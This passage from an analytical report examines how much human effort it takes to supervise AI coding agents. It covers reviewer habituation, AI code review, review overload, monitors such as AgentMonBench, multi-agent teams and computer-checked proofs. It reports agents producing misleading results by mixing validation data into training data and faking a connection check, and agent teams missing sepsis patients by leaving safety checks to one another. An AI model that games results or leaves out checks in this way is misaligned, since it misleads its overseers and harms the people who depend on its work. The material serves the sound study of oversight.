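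The researchers also wrote the lists and highlights by hand. A product would have to generate them automatically, which would introduce further mistakes. Even so, listing assumptions seems worthwhile. A family that lives in Seattle can correct "assumes you are not a Washington resident" in a few seconds, but finding the same assumption in a long series of screenshots could take several minutes.

### Why approval of agents' code rises

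People who review agents' work for months might learn where agents tend to go wrong, or they might stop checking. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues found that 400 repeat reviewers approved a larger share of agents' pull requests over time and commented less. The study covers 11,429 reviews in public projects between January and July 2025. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth.

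Habituation could explain both changes. But the agents may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was usually good and justifiably spent less time reviewing it.

Yu and colleagues used several controls to separate these explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. They also didn't become more lenient overall, since approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. But these results don't rule out that the agents' code got better, which would also raise approval of agents' code alone and wouldn't necessarily make pull requests smaller.

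A more useful control compares the effect of the number of reviews a person has done with the effect of the date. Habituation should depend on the number of reviews, whereas a new version of an agent reaches everyone at about the same time. Approval followed the number of reviews more closely than the date, which is weak evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. The evidence is weak because each reviewer's count always rises with time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

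The researchers put most weight on the finding that people tended to comment less as they approved more (a correlation of −0.56). Better code could also produce this pattern, because reviewers have to comment when they want a change but can approve without commenting.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), weakens the case for habituation a little further. It analysed the wording of 10,104 comments from the same reviews. The variety of vocabulary, the amount of technical detail and the share of comments that suggested an action did not reliably decline, as they might have if reviewers had grown careless. The average comment had 17.6 words in the earliest tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the latest. This is only modest evidence that reviewers stayed careful, because people who approve code without reading it leave no comments to analyse.

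The follow-up confirmed the rise in approval but describes it as small, with about six more approvals per 100 reviews in the second half of people's reviews than in the first. It still couldn't rule out that approval rose because the agents got better. It suggests that the cleanest test would be to count the defects found after projects had accepted the code, which the dataset doesn't record.

Software could improve even if reviewers became less careful. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, so 4 get through. If better agents cut defective changes to 5 and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, 3.5 get through. A project could measure habituation directly by planting similar defects early and late in a reviewer's experience and comparing the catch rates.

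### Automated code review

AI code reviewers can also check the finished code. They read a proposed change and comment on likely faults, whereas the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex decide whether an action may run. AI code review is the only common guardrail that checks whether the agent's work is correct without someone first writing a test.

OpenAI has an automated code reviewer that examines every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier systems usually read only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. In the company's tests, this access helped its GPT-5 model catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms.

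OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time. The calculation behind this choice is roughly

*value of a comment = p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose a correct warning saves 30 minutes of later repair, checking any warning takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 10. The comment is then worth making if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. A comment about a spelling mistake that would cost one minute to fix later is never worth five minutes of checking, even if it is certainly correct.

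The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46 per cent lead the author to change the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. So about half of the comments are useful enough to act on, although a developer may do so just by passing the comment to Codex and asking for a fix.

Of every 100 pull requests written by Codex, 64 receive no comment, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those contain a serious fault. A person who wants to know whether the code is right still has to read all 64 or accept an unknown risk. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes later need bug fixes, but gives no numbers. It also warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

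The same underlying model writes and reviews the code at OpenAI, so it may overlook its own kinds of mistakes. In a test on faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in code by Codex. But Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both in practice, since authors act on its comments at fairly similar rates. A reviewer from a different company might miss different mistakes, but such pairings are still uncommon. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found about 45,000 cases in which one company's product reviewed another's work, 1.6 per cent of the agent-written pull requests it identified.

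An AI code reviewer can also create work for people. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. Projects that adopted it received more pull requests at first, so their maintainers, the people who decide what to accept, had more to review. Contributions by people later declined, but the increase from automated accounts lasted. Reviews became faster for human-written changes and slower for automated ones. Most of the automated accounts ran simple scripts, for example to update outside packages, so the result may not apply to AI agents. It is still a reason to count the total time people spend on review, because a tool that speeds up each review can also attract more code.

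### More code for each reviewer

The amount of code to review is growing quickly. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in June 2026. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

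The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

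The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. These percentages hide how much the total grew. If they start from the same early-2025 baseline as the volume, then for every 100 pull requests the company had before, the numbers are roughly:

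| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company therefore wrote comments on more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, and the number approved without comment almost tripled. AI code review let the company accept far more code than the reviewers could examine, but it did not free them from work.

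A study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault, and they miss code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may not see the same changes.

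It is harder to find out how much time people spend reviewing. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance or closure than other changes of similar size by the same developers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites a much larger figure from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work. Among 22,000 developers, the median time in review was 441.5 per cent higher when their organisations used AI most than when they used it least. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public projects were accepted faster than human ones in every month studied. The share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed also fell over time.

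These results aren't necessarily in conflict, because they measure elapsed time in different settings. A change that waits two days for five minutes of attention counts as two days in review. A project can also accept an agent's change quickly because the change is simple or because nobody looked at it closely. The number of exchanges reflects effort a little better than elapsed time does. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code.

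Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed another 24 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, including reviewing colleagues' code. In the earlier billing example, a sandbox saved about 100 seconds of approvals per job, so saving eight hours a week would take almost 300 jobs.

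The survey has no figure for hours before AI, but 56 per cent of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Forty-seven per cent said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19 per cent said this happened less often. Respondents also reported more code that was subtly wrong. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but broke how people viewed their mail in almost every case, which the team realised only after accepting the change. About 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and those struggling most with reviews may have been keener to answer or too busy to do so.

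Among respondents who used AI for review, 78 per cent said it made their reviews better and 68 per cent said it made them faster. Yet they had as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't use it, if not slightly more. This suggests that any time the tools save has not been enough to offset the extra code to review. It doesn't show that they save no time, since overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use them.

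Respondents rated process changes, such as having authors and tools check the code before it reaches a reviewer, among the most helpful remedies. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review and make corrections before submitting their code. This should spare reviewers some obvious faults, and it returns part of the work to the person who used the agent. If the author spends ten minutes on checks that save the reviewer ten minutes, total supervision effort stays the same. It falls only if the author can check the code faster than the reviewer, which is likely for someone who planned the change and followed the agent's work, but much less likely for someone who gave the agent a one-line prompt and returned after the tests had passed.

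## Larger tasks and several agents at once

A developer who gives an agent a one-line prompt and returns after the tests have passed can influence the work only before it starts and after it ends. When one instruction covers hours of work, the developer interacts with the agent less often but has to specify more at the start. The agent also makes more choices that nobody sees, and a mistake can go unnoticed for much longer.

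### Supervision effort per hour of agent work

Tasks of different lengths are easier to compare if human time is divided by agent time:

*effort per hour = (briefing + review + expected repair) / task length*

Expected repair is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the average time it takes to fix. The formula leaves out approvals and monitoring, on the assumption that guardrails have removed most of both.

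Suppose a developer has four hours of work for an agent and can assign it as eight half-hour tasks or as one four-hour task. All the inputs below are assumptions, and times are in minutes:

| | Each half-hour task | Four-hour task, cheap repair | Four-hour task, costly repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of a wrong turn | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| Repair after a wrong turn | 30 | 60 | 150 |
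| Expected repair | 3 | 34 | 85 |
| Total | 18 | 114 | 165 |
| Effort per hour of agent work | 36 | 29 | 41 |

If each half-hour of work has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, all eight go well only 43 per cent of the time, so the larger task goes wrong 57 per cent of the time. With these numbers, the larger task saves effort if the average repair takes less than about 112 minutes. If reviewing everything together takes as long as eight separate reviews (80 minutes instead of 60), the limit falls to about 77 minutes.

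The developer could also skim the four-hour task in 15 minutes. If repairs were quick, effort would then seem to fall to 17 minutes per hour, but any silent defects the developer missed would add to repair time later.

The work needed to repair an error depends heavily on how late someone discovers it. In a four-hour task that followed the median pattern of the 95 failed runs Wang and colleagues traced, the agent would go wrong after about 43 minutes and might build on the mistake for another 2 hours 40 minutes.

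An earlier check could often have helped. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. If a ten-minute check after the first hour halved the expected repair time, effort in the high-effort case would fall from 41 to 33 minutes per hour, which would make the larger task worthwhile again. In the low-effort case, the check would save only about 7 minutes over the whole task.

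The person would usually have to do more than restore the agent's earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These judgements came from a language model, and many of the runs were short, so the figures are a rough guide to work that lasts for hours.

### How long people let agents run

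In 2025, many organisations limited how long their agents ran without human intervention. Between July and October that year, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had their agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests. The teams limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs caused delays.

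With a limit of ten steps, an agent that needs 200 steps would stop about 20 times, and at two minutes per stop that would take 40 minutes of somebody's time. But the runs may be short partly because the jobs were short. Pan and colleagues' respondents also probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as lasting estimates, and agents have improved a great deal since their study, so the 68 per cent may be well out of date.

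Coding agents already had more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns, using data mostly from late 2025. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

| Measure | Starting figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
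| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions suggests that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and instead step in while the agent is working. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but 91 per cent of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users' turns lasted twice as long as beginners', they would interrupt slightly less often per hour of agent work.

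Users make many interruptions for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions. They made another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Experience may not have caused the change, either. The figures relating automatic approval and interruptions to experience appear to follow accounts opened after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published them. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the shift is people changing that setting.

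The longest turns are weak evidence about ordinary use, because only one turn in 1,000 was that long. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell 39 per cent in four months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall more encouraging, because it makes it more likely that the agent needed less correction than that staff had stopped checking its work. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how long the interventions took or how many errors the staff missed.

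People seem to supervise agents less closely on complex tasks. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking more questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The agent asks only when it notices that it is uncertain, so its questions can't replace a check that doesn't depend on its judgement.

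There are few newer figures on how closely people supervise. The ninefold increase in time between interruptions in auto mode is more recent, but it doesn't measure human effort. A later Anthropic study, based on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That figure doesn't separate time spent supervising from time the agent works while people do something else.

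### Choices the user never sees

An agent that works for hours has to make many decisions its instructions don't cover. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare several AI models on a quiz, without saying how to score unanswered questions. The agent picks a rule and reports a ranking. A different rule might reverse the ranking, but the researcher doesn't know the agent made a choice.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors can find such choices and report them to the user. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers removed requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find the behaviour in the code that the instructions no longer specified. In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program, all of which contradicted its documentation but passed the existing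 tests. One change made a program score answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match.

FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up. The monitor received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked.

Eight models served as monitors. They worked first from the original material and then from a version that the researchers' software had organised into linked pieces of evidence. Scores run from 0 to 1:

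| Part of the benchmark | Lowest and highest score, original material | Lowest and highest score, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finding unspecified behaviour | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining what had changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifying the user's later concern | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

These scores can't be read as catch rates. The SpecGAP score, for example, also falls when a monitor raises false alarms, and other language models did the grading. Still, even the best monitors were far from reliable, and the top score was lowest on FeedbackTrace, the part closest to everyday supervision.

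Longer records made the task harder. On FeedbackTrace, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 per cent of records in the shortest third, but 42 per cent in the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the figure for the longest third to 53 per cent. A monitor may therefore help least with the long runs that people find hardest to review.

Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to Codex for five research tasks. In one, the agent had added validation data, meant only for testing, to the training data, which produced an apparent improvement. In another, a connection check had passed because it reused a stored response instead of contacting the outside service. Codex disclosed all five problems to the user with the monitor and none without it. The researchers based the tasks on known problems, so the result shows that the monitor can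 help, but not how often it would in ordinary work.

A monitor with these scores would reduce the review work only partly. Suppose a four-hour run involves six important choices, and the monitor finds three of them. The user can settle those three in a few minutes, but still has to read the full record to find the others. A user who assumes the monitor's list is complete will save much more time but miss half of the choices.

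### Running several sessions at once

The effort per hour also determines fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep busy. If the task length counts as neglect time, and briefing, review and repair count as interaction time, then

*fan-out = 60 / minutes of effort per hour + 1*

In the earlier example, fan-out is 2.7 with half-hour tasks. With the four-hour task, it is 3.1 if repairs take little work and 2.5 if they take a lot. Making the task eight times longer raises fan-out by at most 0.4, because most of the human work grows with the task.

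The formula also gives the most time a person can spend on each hour of agent work when running a given number of agents. The engineer at Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once can keep up if he spends no more than 20 to 30 minutes per hour. Someone with ten agents has less than 7 minutes per hour, or about 27 minutes for a four-hour task, but briefing and review alone take 80 minutes in the example. A person who keeps ten agents busy on such tasks must be skimming most of the results, unless something else checks them.

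Waiting lowers fan-out further. If the developer gets to each four-hour run 30 minutes after it finishes, fan-out drops from 3.1 to 2.7 when repairs take little effort. An idle coding agent does no damage, though, and the developer may not mind leaving one idle overnight. The greater danger is that a developer with a queue of finished work may be tempted to review it too quickly.

### Agents that check one another

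A person can also supervise many agents by putting one in charge of the rest and dealing only with that coordinator. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

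Teams caught fewer cases than single agents with all five models. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. At 59 points, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis than the single agent's did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A person who has seen a model work safely alone therefore can't predict how a team of the same model will behave.

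Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it after discovering this. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three differences.

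This explanation may be weaker than it looks. The model that searched the records for these behaviours had access to each program's results, which could have biased it towards finding lapses in the bad runs, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours helped to explain the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the teams' average score by 32 points. Asking for both would take a person only a few more minutes of briefing.

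Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, but the teams were also pursuing a goal they had been given. If a user asks for both low costs and few missed patients without saying which matters more, the agents have to choose. The user could avoid some of this problem by ranking the goals at the start and testing the complete program at the end. Reviewing its eight parts separately might never reveal how many patients the program misses.

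### When a computer can check the result

Much larger teams of agents have worked with very little human supervision in mathematics. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular intermediate theorem soon.

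Anthropic doesn't report how many hours people spent, but the effort per hour of agent work must have been very small. If 24 agents worked around the clock for 11 days, they did about 6,300 hours of work. Even three people working ten hours a day throughout would have spent about 3 minutes per agent-hour, compared with 29 to 41 minutes in the earlier example. This estimate leaves out the time people spent building the tools.

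Lean makes this possible because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A false intermediate statement can waste the agents' time, but it can't lead to a false theorem at the end. People therefore didn't have to read the proof's 29,511 theorems. They had to check that the final statement was the intended one, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the checking software worked.

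Checking a proof by hand takes far longer. Several mathematicians examined Andrew Wiles's original 1993 proof intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles then needed about a year to repair it.

The Claude agents also reviewed one another's statements, which caught several false ones early. One false statement passed an agent's review, but another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first agent had only argued about. Weak reviews could waste time in the Fermat project, but Lean would still have rejected a false proof, whereas a missed error in the sepsis task could remain in the finished program.

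People's work shifted to preparing the project and verifying the checker itself. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University helped build. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia, explains that the platform organises a project as a tree of linked statements that people and agents can work on in parallel.

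Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, so its "proved" mark did not show that the whole proof fitted together. Anthropic's team recompiled everything as a single project outside the platform and ran two external checking tools. One confirmed that the theorem's statement was the right one, and the other rechecked the proof with an independently written version of Lean's core checker.

Such precautions are worthwhile because proof checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that allowed a bogus proof of the same theorem to pass. The proof was short enough to fit on a screen, and the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A second checker with different code is less likely to have the same bug.

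Other projects used more human judgement. For *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), three engineers coordinated the agents, while mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the key intermediate statements and helped with difficult steps. Preparation began in May 2026. AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000, not including the value of people's time.

Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that staff gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. At first, one of the company's Lean experts had to teach them good taste. Taste matters more in a reference work than in a single theorem because people will reuse the work's definitions. Lean can confirm that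 a proof is valid, but not that the definitions it uses are the ones mathematicians wanted.

Few everyday tasks have a goal as short and exact as Fermat's Last Theorem. To get the same assurance for the billing program, someone would have to write down precisely how it should treat refunds, discounts, taxes and rounding, and then check that the specification matched what the business wanted. That moves effort from review to briefing, and saves time overall only if the specification is much easier to check than the program.

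A correct result can also leave a lot of work to do. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own proof. Claude described it as unreadable as mathematics, full of duplicated statements and unfit for Lean's main public library in its current form. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files. At five minutes each, those repairs would take a person more than 470 hours. Agents can make them too, and Lean can check them, but anyone who wants to learn from the proof or build on it still has to understand what the agents wrote.
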